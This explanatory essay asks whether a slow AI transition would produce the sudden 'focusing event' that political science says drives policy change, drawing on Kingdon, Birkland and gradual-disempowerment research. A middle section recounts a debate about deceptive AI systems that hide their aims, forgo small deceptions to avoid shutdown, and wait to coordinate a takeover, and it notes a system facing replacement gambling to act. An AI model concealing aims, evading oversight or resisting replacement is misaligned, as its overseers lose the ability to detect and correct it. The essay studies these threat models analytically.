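# Whether a slow AI transition leaves societies without a warning event to act on

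## What the disagreement is about

AI systems can do a growing share of desk work, and forecasters disagree about how soon they will take over much of the rest. The AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* forecasts that a self-improvement loop will start in two to ten years and would end in vastly more capable systems. It contrasts this with the much slower progress that the "AI as Normal Technology" team expects.

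Some writers on AI reject the view that slower progress is safer because it leaves more time to adjust. They argue that societies make large, coordinated changes only after a sudden and visible shock, and that a transition lasting decades would displace people without producing one. Others reply that a slow transition gives people more small failures to learn from and gives opponents more time to organise. The dispute is mostly about what makes governments act, so much of the relevant theory comes from political science.

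### Slow, fast, and what counts as a warning

In a slow transition, advanced AI spreads through the economy and government over decades, with no single step that changes most people's position. A region might lose its bank branches this way, with one closing every few years as customers gradually switch to banking on their phones. A fast transition brings changes of the same total size within months or a few years, as if every branch had shut in one summer. The total must be the same because otherwise the comparison would be between large and small changes.

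The phrase "slow takeoff" in writing on AI safety doesn't mean a slow transition in the sense used here. One common definition requires only that world output double over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that doubled in four years would count as a fast transition here.

A warning event is a harm or near-harm, short of catastrophe, that could prompt a society to act. A pan fire that scorches the kitchen wall is a similar warning for a family, which may or may not respond by buying a smoke alarm.

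Gradual displacement means that AI takes over work and decisions from people step by step, often when employers choose not to hire. Suppose a claims clerk at an insurance firm retires, and her manager never advertises the post because software already drafts most of her letters. Nobody has lost a job, but there is one fewer to apply for. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that such displacement ends with humans unable to influence the economy, culture and the state. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, answers "Not necessarily" to the question of whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it.

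### How crises turn into laws

The standard account of crises and policy goes back to the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health care and transport policy and published his theory in 1984. He described three parallel streams.

The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn about them from indicators such as the unemployment rate, feedback on existing programmes, and sudden events. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists share and modify, often for years, until they look workable, affordable and acceptable. The politics stream covers the public mood, elections, interest groups and who holds office. A policy window is the short period when a problem, an available solution and political will coincide, so that a law can pass.

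Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that these steps need not happen in textbook order. Attention jumps quickly from one problem to the next, while a serious proposal takes years to mature, so advocates usually have their solution ready first and wait for a problem to attach it to. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, define these advocates, known as policy entrepreneurs, as individuals who put considerable time, energy and resources into changing the agenda. Most windows for policy change close before anyone uses them. A country that suffered an AI disaster with no worked-out bill in circulation could easily miss its chance to legislate.

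Both crises and worsening indicators can open a window in this theory. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* gives the example of the early 2000s, when a rising count of opioid deaths drew policymakers' attention. But Kingdon thought that indicators are often not enough and that problems "need a little push", which a disaster can supply. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, adds that entrepreneurs can open windows themselves. He also describes later work that divides the window into an agenda window, in which a problem is matched with a proposal, and a decision window, in which the proposal has to survive party bargaining and vetoes. An event can therefore lead to a proposal without producing a law.

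Kingdon called the sudden events "focusing events" and defined them loosely. In 1997 Birkland, in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, made the idea measurable. By his definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote in full, a potential focusing event has these features:

- It is sudden and relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of harm to come.
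- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest".
- Policymakers and the public learn of it virtually at the same time.

In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) later tied the term "focusing event" more firmly to a particular time and place. He proposed dropping symbols that suddenly catch on and policymakers' personal experiences, both of which Kingdon had included. He kept the word "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event will get until its effects have played out. If that is right, nobody can be sure in advance that a future AI incident will rouse the public, or that none will.

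Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed issues such as nuclear energy, smoking and car safety over time and found long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. They argued that a government can handle thousands of issues at once if it leaves each to a small community of specialists, but Congress and the president can attend to only a few at a time. Within a specialist community, one interest may hold a "policy monopoly", supported by an institution in charge of the policy and a positive public image of it. While outsiders stay uninterested, the monopoly withstands pressure and policy changes little. Once the image shifts, newcomers get involved and attract more attention, and policy can change greatly in a short time. American nuclear power kept its monopoly while people associated it with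 economic progress and technical expertise, and began to lose it when opponents linked it to danger and environmental damage.

This theory predicts that policy responses come abruptly but leaves open whether their causes must be abrupt too, though people often cite it as evidence that change needs a shock. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, compare policy to a pile of sand onto which someone drops grains slowly and steadily, causing landslides, some small and some huge, with no large push behind any of them. They write that a burst of policy change can follow "a mighty blow" or "relatively minor events that add up over longer periods of time". Their example is US crime policy. In the late 1960s, as crime rose and disorder spread through many cities, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all increased together. Congress passed a major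 crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Coverage, concern and hearings reinforced one another, and they decline to name any of the three as the primary cause. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, also warns against equating these bursts with single events.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the pessimistic argument runs like this:

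1. Societies make large, coordinated responses only to a harm that is sudden, visible and attributable to its cause.
2. A slow transition spreads its harm so thinly, over years and over people, that no single harm fits that description.
3. So a slow transition goes unanswered.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to reject at least one.

Critics who expect a slow transition to produce many small failures reject premise 2. They can say that a slow transition can still contain sudden events. For example, a hospital's AI system could mix up a ward's prescriptions one night in the middle of a forty-year transition, and the local paper would report it the next morning. Some of these failures will be near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not because of luck or late correction. Premise 2 also fails if people judge how far their situation has changed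 and pay little attention to how quickly it changed, because small yearly losses would then eventually register as one large loss.

Some critics reject premise 1, arguing that a slow transition gives opponents time to organise. Unions, professional bodies and parties might then win laws without any sudden harm to point to. The premise is also doubtful if experience of a problem builds up over time. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which repeated experience of the same problem tended to open policy windows, while one-off events tended not to.

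According to premise 1, societies act only after a sudden harm, so a single large reform made without a crisis would defeat the argument. Its defenders would do better to claim that societies rarely act without a sudden harm. That claim is harder to refute, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that societies will probably not respond to a slow transition.

The argument as stated doesn't show that a slow transition is more dangerous than a fast one, though some people also draw that conclusion. They would need to show that a fast transition produces a warning event early enough to be useful and that people then respond well. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes tests for an effective warning, including that it is likely to occur, comes while prevention is still possible, and makes an impression. The essay concludes that quite plausibly no event will produce an appropriate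 response. If so, people could fail to respond appropriately to a fast transition too, and speed would matter less than either side supposes.

### What the word "shock" runs together

The argument treats a shock as one thing. At least five properties hide in the word, and speed is only one of them.

Suddenness is how quickly the harm arrives. Total size is how much harm there is in the end, which is by definition the same in the slow and fast transitions being compared. Concentration is how much of the harm falls on one place or group. An industry can shrink slowly across a country and still cause a shock in one town, if the town's only large employer closes in a single day.

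Attribution is the public's belief that AI caused a given harm, whether or not it did. A firm that lays off staff might blame AI when the cause was falling sales, or the reverse. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* treats failed attribution as the main reason candidate events fail to rouse anyone, because the link between the harm and the AI behind it is not immediately clear and the public discussion ends in confusion. A comment under it quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who wrote that a warning "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that what alarms one person is to another a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. Fast transitions have this problem too, since people can argue for years about the cause of a harm that arrived overnight.

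Surprise is also separate from suddenness, since experts may expect a sudden event for decades, as they do with earthquakes on a known fault. According to DeLeo and colleagues, claims that nobody could have foreseen an event consistently make it more influential, because officials can attribute the damage to chance and escape blame. With AI, officials may struggle to claim ignorance because so many warnings about job loss and loss of control have been published. They might prefer to deny that there was a problem.

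COVID-19 dominated the agenda of Congress, but DeLeo and colleagues argue that it does not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, because it was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts, it was global, and American policymakers seem to have known of the danger weeks or months before the general public. To account for such cases, they sort crises by how fast the indicators of harm build up and how long the effects last. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, however, treats COVID-19 as a prime example of a focusing event.

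| | Effects last weeks to a couple of months | Effects last many months or longer |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm builds up gradually** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention from US policymakers | Avian influenza: time to prepare, and some preparation |
| **Harm builds up rapidly** | SARS in 2003: a spike of attention that soon faded | COVID-19: a crowded agenda and several policy windows |

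A slow AI transition would belong in the same category as avian influenza, a hazard that built up gradually. Policymakers used the slow build-up to revisit how agencies would handle a public health emergency and who would be liable for vaccines. DeLeo and colleagues expect this kind of build-up to lead more readily to preparation for a hazard than to systemic change to avoid it. That forecast is less bleak than one in which the transition goes "unanswered", though perhaps not by much if a slow transition requires systemic change. The comparison is a stretch, because by "gradual" they mean several months or some years, and an AI transition might take forty years. They also note that a problem can move from gradual to rapid build-up with little notice.

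### Warnings about machines and warnings about people

Much of the discussion of AI warnings concerns systems that misbehave. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines its subject as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", where misalignment means that a system pursues something its makers did not intend. A 2026 *Q&A* from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, covers the related danger of loss of control, in which a model departs from its authorised limits and its human operator can no longer prevent the results. IST expects this to come "gradually, and then suddenly". Such an incident at least has a date, and investigators can look for the system responsible.

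If people were losing their place in the economy and in government, the signs might be a smaller share of national income going to wages, fewer openings for graduates, and officials signing whatever the software drafts. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner bought it to do, so engineers searching for misaligned behaviour could find nothing wrong while the displacement continued.

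A warning about one kind of risk may therefore not lead to action on the other. After a frightening incident with a misbehaving system, a government might order security tests and tighter controls on developers, but the insurance manager would still leave the clerk's post empty. Similarly, mass protest over jobs might win wage subsidies without changing how AI systems are tested.

Some evidence suggests that politicians respond differently to public concern about jobs and about misbehaving AI systems. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff of public attention to AI on social media and the agenda of the US Congress. Public discussion of AI's economic side influenced policymakers' attention, but discussion of its ethics did not. Worry about jobs may therefore reach Congress more easily than its lack of drama suggests. But the finding concerns attention, which is still far from legislation,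 and it is unclear whether the public would see a misbehaving system as an ethical issue.

A sudden AI incident could also affect policy on gradual harms. On Kingdon's account, advocates with a finished bill on wage insurance might use public anger over an AI security breach to promote it, much as advocates attach pet projects to whatever legislation is moving. Or the breach might take up the little attention Congress has for AI that year, and the bill would wait for another policy window.

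## The case that slow change never produces a crisis

People who hold the pessimistic view tend to present its first premise as common sense. *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that "without a warning shot, humans tend not to act." Its author used to eat at a pizzeria in Rome several times a week despite knowing this was unhealthy, but changed the habit almost immediately after a routine blood test showed high triglycerides, a type of fat.

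The story fits the premise less well than it seems to. The author took the danger seriously because of a number on a lab report, which Kingdon would call an indicator, without suffering any sudden harm. The story supports the view that people need something to make a danger feel real, which is weaker than the view that they need a shock.

The second premise is that a slow transition offers no such moment, and some writers state it bluntly. In *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, Eisenpress (2024) describes one path to human extinction as "gradual, with no single dramatic moment". He compares it to the way Hitler and Putin gained power through democratic processes and then removed the checks on it bit by bit. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) goes further, arguing that human irrelevance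 "would be invisible because it would be gradual" and that by the time people saw it, they could no longer reverse it.

Sahoo also argues that visible crises could make things worse, because a government has only so many analysts, investigators and emergency funds, and each crisis pulls them away from long-term work. Economists who can forecast a slow decline eventually leave an office that keeps interrupting them. If that is right, a run of small AI accidents would leave a society less able to deal with displacement, contrary to what the optimists expect. In Sahoo's simulation, standard safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35. But Sahoo built these feedback loops into the model, so the figures illustrate the argument and don't test it.

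### Losing influence in the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues develop the idea in most detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, for example. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen these systems run without human work and thought. AI that replaces human work would weaken both people's control over the systems and the systems' dependence on people.

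Wages have equaled about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output, so firms largely produce what people want. If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and firms have less reason to serve them. Strikes also become less effective, because a walkout hardly hurts an employer whose software keeps working.

Economic growth could hide the change. In the milder version of the scenario, people get richer through investments or government payments while making a shrinking share of economic decisions. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early wage data would look good. The collapse might serve as a warning event, but it would come late, when employers already needed far fewer people.

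Ideas and customs have always needed human followers, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat material could keep such an ideology going without many human believers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and inter-tribal ties are in some ways livelier than ever, although their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Humans could similarly have plenty of culture to enjoy but little say over where culture in general was heading.

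States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. With enough AI, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits, police its streets with fewer humans who might disobey an order, and predict protests early enough to stop them. It could still hold elections. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the "rentier state", which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and has less need to respond to its citizens.

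Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice this and coordinate to stop it, mainly because of obstacles to resisting it more than to noticing it. Firms that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion. Remedies can also backfire. If the government pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people no longer need wages, but they become dependent on a state that doesn't need them.

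The rentier-state parallel also concerns resistance. It suggests that governments neglect citizens who have no leverage, but gives no reason to think that those citizens don't notice the neglect. A crisis can alert people who haven't noticed a problem, but it does much less when they noticed long ago and have nothing left to bargain with.

Kulveit and colleagues think that people can still intervene in the decline, and they want researchers to track measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation. Those proposals only make sense if people who look for a slow decline can find it.

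It is also unclear how slow "gradual" is. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the argument is if anything too cautious, warns in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover. He cites Benjamin Todd's estimate of perhaps five to ten years. That is much shorter than a transition lasting decades, so someone could accept the whole hypothesis and still think a slower transition would be safer.

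### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes by which AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The "decisive" route is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until some triggering event causes a collapse. By then, the trigger can be a shock that a healthier society would absorb.

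She compares the second route to the frog that supposedly stays in slowly heating water until it boils, and to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a large total.

She illustrates the route with a scenario set in 2040. Fake video and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People thought the early security breaches were isolated incidents and saw the pattern only later.

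The scenario does include crises. An attack on a national power grid happens on a particular day, and no government would miss it. But people in the scenario don't connect one crisis with another. A government might respond to each attack by improving network security and never ask what the attacks have in common with the propaganda and the lost jobs. This problem of attribution would also arise in a fast transition.

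Kasirzadeh also attributes some of the economic damage in her scenario to speed, because firms adopt AI too quickly for workers to move into other jobs. This part of the scenario supports a slower transition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, groups them with writers who assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted.

### Why suddenness is on the list

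The 2026 LessWrong essay mentioned earlier proposes eight criteria for an effective warning and applies them to AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure.

- **Likely:** the event is plausible on present knowledge.
- **Timely:** it comes while people can still prevent the catastrophe.
- **Visceral:** it makes an impression.
- **Sudden:** the event, or the part of it that people feel, takes place over a short time.
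- **Unexpected:** it falls well outside what observers thought plausible, so they re-examine their beliefs.
- **Attribution:** people believe that AI caused it.
- **Backlash:** it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
- **Response availability:** well-placed advocates already have a workable policy to offer.

Suddenness matters because a sudden event gives a whole society the same moment to react to. Without one, people get used to each small change before the next arrives. The essay allows that a society might still wake up to a slow change, "but it seems much harder".

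The essay's best example is armed robots. Films have primed audiences for decades to fear machines that hunt people, yet the press covered robot assaults in Ukraine as defence-industry news. Drones were hunting soldiers there from 2024. Ground robots then began to support infantry, Russian soldiers surrendered to machines during robot-only assaults, and in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using unmanned platforms alone. Elsewhere, drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 provoked outrage in the regions concerned but no lasting response. The essay suggests that the shock may come only when viewers see machines confront a crowd of their fellow citizens, and that by then people may be too used to the machines to react.

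The example supports the idea of step-by-step normalisation, but the steps with war robots took about two years. If people can get used to something that quickly, the number of steps may matter more than the number of years, and a fast transition made of many small steps could go unnoticed too. The calm also has other possible explanations. Most viewers saw the war only on a screen, and many may have approved of the robots, which Ukraine's General Staff credits with cutting casualties among its personnel by up to 30%.

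The essay leaves job loss for later work, though it lists majority unemployment or underemployment among other candidate warnings. Gradual displacement fails the test of suddenness by definition. It might provoke more backlash than the robots, because a worker whose job disappears has an obvious grievance and often a small share of the gains.

### Eight million or eighty million

In *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, a May 2026 New York Times column, Ezra Klein argues that mass unemployment is unlikely and that a smaller wave of job losses could be harder to handle. He thinks the country would have to restructure its economy if AI displaced 80 million workers, but that if it displaced 8 million, Americans would again suggest that the workers were at fault, offer some retraining that doesn't work and move on. He cites pandemic income support as a precedent for the large case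 and the response to jobs lost to Chinese competition as a precedent for the small one. He says the government might act if every trucker lost his job, but he expects it to do very little if unemployment among truckers merely tripled.

This argument is often the most persuasive part of the pessimistic case, but it compares harms that differ in size rather than speed. The pandemic was both huge and fast, and it hit so many people that blaming them made little sense, so we can't tell from that case alone which of these features led to increased spending.

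Klein's point becomes relevant to speed if we assume that politicians respond only to the current year's job losses. Suppose AI displaces 80 million American workers over forty years, or 2 million a year. By Klein's figures, about 5 million Americans leave or lose a job every month, so the displaced would be roughly one in thirty of the people who leave or lose a job each year. Every year for forty years, politicians would see a problem smaller than the small one Klein describes.

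But each year's displaced workers add to those from earlier years. If they all stayed out of work, their number would reach 8 million after four years and keep growing until it resembled Klein's large case. If most of them retired early or took worse jobs, the unemployment rate might never reflect the harm. The pessimist's argument therefore holds only if the harm becomes hard to see as it accumulates, or if people stop counting it.

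### Mechanisms that depend on slowness

Pessimists propose about six mechanisms that keep a harm from becoming a crisis. To show that a slow transition is worse than a fast one, they need mechanisms that weaken as change speeds up, and only two clearly do.

The first is a shifting baseline, the habit of judging the present against the recent past. A graduate in the thirtieth year of a slow transition would probably compare her prospects with those of her older sister, who also struggled to find work, and might not know how easily her grandmother found a first job. In a transition lasting three years, everyone over twenty would remember life before it. How far people reset their standards this way is a question for experiments, and the case of the Ukrainian robots suggests that some of it can happen quickly. But the forgetting that happens as one generation replaces another takes decades,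 so it is specific to slow change.

Slow change also means that different groups lose their work at different times. Insurance clerks might lose theirs in the fifth year, translators in the ninth and junior accountants in the fourteenth. By the time the accountants are looking for allies, the clerks have retired or found other work. Each group is small enough for politicians to ignore. In a fast transition, all of them would be looking for work at the same time.

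Hiring freezes make organising even harder. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that firms may use AI to close the "entry ramps" into some sectors. Young people who are never hired have no former colleagues to organise with, and may not know that the jobs ever existed. This can also happen in a fast transition, but the losses would then fall on the same few graduating classes, whose members could at least compare experiences.

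This mechanism works best for occupations spread thinly across a country, and worst where a town depends on one large employer.

### Mechanisms that work at any speed

Slow change is often said to scatter blame. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. A woman who loses her job at a furniture firm might blame her manager, cheap imports or her own lack of qualifications, and all three might have contributed.

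However, *Catastrophe through Chaos*, a personal post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes much the same confusion in a transition that goes from transformative AI to superintelligence in six months to three years. Companies say they had to race because their rivals were racing, and governments blame other countries. Blame is hard to assign because many parties act at once under pressure. A slow transition probably makes it somewhat harder, since forty years would include more recessions and trade disputes that people could blame instead.

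People also accept each step because it brings a benefit. An insurer that doesn't replace a clerk who leaves saves a salary, and its customers may get their letters sooner. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that hold back to lose out to competitors, so even a reluctant manager would have little choice. None of this requires a slow transition, and faster competitors would increase the pressure.

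As these benefits grow, people can come to tolerate more harm. In the scenario of *Catastrophe through Chaos*, AI agents regularly make mistakes, some of them fatal. Developers reply that accidents happen with every technology, including self-driving cars, and that the benefits are larger. The post grants that they are right about the systems in use at the time, since the critics are worried about the more capable systems that come next. It concludes that "No failure mode is sufficient to justify bigger actions." An accident that would cause outrage today would seem small compared with the benefits of AI by then.

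A reader of the post objected that dozens of deaths in a single incident would cause alarm. The reader also said that French voters have always considered nuclear accidents small compared with the benefits of nuclear power, while German and Italian voters think the opposite. If so, large benefits don't determine how much harm a public will accept. The scenario has billions of highly capable AIs in use by 2030, so tolerance of harm needs only a few years to grow.

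The last mechanism is the loss of bargaining power. Thezvi points out that ordinary people can strike, rebel, vote or simply stop turning up to work. For now the system needs their work, but once it doesn't, refusing to work is no longer a threat, and that was their strongest one. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* adds that by the time displacement shows up in tax receipts or political anger, institutions may already be deeply damaged.

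Whether this happens depends on how fast people lose leverage compared with how fast they come to understand what is happening. If a transition takes ten times as long and people learn at the same pace as before, they'll understand it while they still have most of their leverage. By itself, this mechanism is a reason to go slowly. It becomes a reason not to only if slow change delays understanding even more than it delays the loss of leverage, and the pessimist has to rely on shifting baselines and scattered victims to argue that it does.

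People who do no paid work can also have political power. Pensioners, for example, vote in large numbers, and politicians court them. But they live in states that still depend on human labour, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that don't.

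## The case that slow change brings more warnings and more resistance

People who think a slow transition is safer reply to the pessimists that weak AI systems will fail in small ways before strong ones can fail in large ways. They also argue that people may see where the change is heading and organise against it.

### Small failures before large ones

The reply about machines assumes that AI abilities grow without a great jump from one generation of systems to the next. If so, a system able to steal a billion dollars would have predecessors able to steal a thousand dollars, and someone would probably catch one of those first.

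*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the "normal technology" view, describes how driverless Waymo cars crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night. The problem was obvious to people in the flats next door, and they knew which company to call about it.

Deception is a harder case, because a system that hides its aims might produce no small failures to learn from. AI safety researchers debated this online while discussing whether future AI systems will resemble one another. The original post predicted that most users would run copies or close variants of the same few models. If the first advanced system is deceptive and its makers miss this, the copies will be deceptive too. They could all behave well until they were strong enough to act together, and by then nobody could undo the result.

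A critic replied that this story requires a discontinuity, in which the world's AI systems, taken together, go from barely deceiving anyone to a coordinated takeover with nothing in between. People deceive one another all the time without being able to take over the world, and the critic saw no reason to expect AI systems to be different. For instance, an AI system might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. If no warnings came, the likely explanation would be a jump in ability.

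A third participant thought that warnings could be missing even if AI systems improved gradually. If the systems became good at deceiving people and at judging whether a takeover would succeed before they were able to take over, they would wait until they could win, and the first attempt anyone saw would succeed. Similarly, sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them, so the captain gets no warning even though support for the mutiny grew gradually.

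The critic accepted this for takeovers but still expected smaller deceptions to come to light. The third participant answered that small deceptions are risky for the system too, since the chief executive would want the money back and shut it down. That gives a patient system a reason to leave the money alone. But the system has to be good enough at concealment to know when people would catch it, and the critic expected clumsier systems to come first. A system about to be replaced might also gamble on a plan with little chance of success. The post's author doubted this, because the replacement would probably have similar aims.

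They also meant different things by a warning. The critic counted anything that could create agreement among experts, including a discovery in a laboratory. The third participant had been thinking of deaths or millions of dollars in losses, on the view that evidence of danger would be plentiful and would leave most people unmoved. Asked for numbers, the critic gave these, assuming no jump in ability and no solution to the problem by then:

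| Warning | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to reputation | 95% |
| Acts comparable to crimes, such as embezzlement | 90% |
| Major damage that would be huge news | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

These are one person's guesses, but even this optimist thought the most alarming kind of warning unlikely.

The third participant conceded that small deceptions are to be expected if the transition is slow, spread across many developers, and made up of varied systems. This is a large concession, but a slow transition doesn't necessarily meet the other two conditions. For example, the systems would not be varied if every bank and hospital ran the same three models for forty years.

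Continuous growth can also be fast. AI abilities could pass through every stage in eighteen months, and the small failures would still come first, but a longer transition gives people more time to act on each failure. In a related discussion, the critic described companies losing millions of dollars to a faulty AI system and changing course several months later, and the third participant worried that this response was too slow. A six-month delay would take up a third of an eighteen-month transition but only one-eightieth of a forty-year one.

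Believing that AI abilities grow continuously can itself be dangerous. Suppose a company wants to release a much more capable model, and someone warns that it may be deceptive. The company replies that abilities grow continuously and that no earlier model has done serious harm by deceiving people, so this one won't cause a catastrophe. The critic thought a company might well reason like this, and would probably make a similar argument. But a clean record doesn't rule out deception, since a crew planning a mutiny could have one too.

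### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general case for learning from small errors in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to the rule that nobody should try anything new without proof that it is safe, because people discover many dangers and many remedies only by trying things. He thought "anticipation", or efforts to prevent dangers, made sense where people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. Elsewhere he favoured "resilience", the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear. His argument works best when errors are small enough to survive and people can recognise them as errors.

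In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect AI's economic effects to take decades. However fast the laboratories move, firms have to turn each new method into products and then change how they work. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

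On this account, slow adoption gives organisations repeated chances to catch mistakes, because they try a new system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down, and it would never get to make a consequential decision.

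Real organisations are less careful than the robot's owner. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its success in the tests came from detecting sepsis that a doctor had already diagnosed. People identified the cause of the failure well enough to correct it, but they did so after the tool had reached patients. The case is therefore better evidence that institutions can correct errors than that they catch them early.

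In the Flash Crash of 2010, the market plunged suddenly, and automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that automatically halt trading. Finance had been automating for years before the crash, so a slow transition can include a sudden event that people respond to.

Self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop, are the essay's most hopeful example. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause commercial success, which is plausible, though they compare only four companies.

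Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a case that went worse than car safety. After a car crash, investigators can usually work out whether the car was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute which harms social media's recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

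Gradual displacement looks much more like social media. Trial and error corrects only what the organisation running the trial regards as an error, and an insurer that leaves a retired clerk's post unfilled regards that as a saving. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect warnings about faulty machines, but much less reason to expect warnings about people losing their place in the economy.

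Narayanan and Kapoor rank job losses, inequality and concentrated power above catastrophic misalignment, although they doubt that these will threaten human survival. They recommend stronger safety nets. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that they should have been clearer about how resilience helps deal with diffuse risks. They also argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, which gives individuals, firms and governments many points to intervene.

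*AI is not normal technology* objects that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Electrification left people with plenty of work to move into. If AI eventually does the new work as well, forty years of adjustment might only delay the point at which people have no work to move into.

Governments may also waste the time they have. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan call policy responses on resilience "underwhelming" and blame this partly on the many veto points in American government. They add that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A slow transition could therefore still bring sudden, visible attacks. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and the industry eventually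 responded with better patching and rewards for people who reported flaws.

### People who push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences points out that the gradual scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the risks. Feedback can also counteract a change, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. Protest and regulation could counteract AI's risks in this way, but Jedlička thinks both scenarios reduce the public to "relatively static onlookers".

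He first argues that people respond to what they believe is happening. A false rumour that a bank is failing, for example, can make it fail if enough customers withdraw their money. Similarly, he argues that the true cause of corporate layoffs matters less than who or what the public blames for them. This weakens the pessimists' point about scattered blame, since voters could turn against AI even if no economist had traced the losses to it. But they could instead blame immigrants or foreign competition, which would make a response to AI less likely.

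People then have to turn their beliefs into organised action, which takes shared aims, resources and political opportunity. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier victims of automation. He cites the Writers Guild of America, which bargained and went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI.

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a point at which AI advances beyond human control or comprehension. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that comes from people expecting that point, perhaps long before any such technology exists. If enough people expect AI to take their jobs, they may win laws that stop it from doing so, and the forecast will be false partly because people believed it. This goes against the pessimists' first premise, because people would be acting on predicted harm before suffering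 it.

He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, because their institutions differ. In a slow transition, a country that automated late could first see what happened in those that automated earlier.

His history supports these claims unevenly. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters, who broke machines in nineteenth-century England, was often short-lived. The printing press helped people challenge the Church, but there the technology aided the rebellion, and printing continued. Parliament did direct a technology in 1846, when it passed an act settling a dispute over railway gauges in Britain. In the United States, however, the same gauge became standard largely because the Union won the Civil War, which was itself a major shock.

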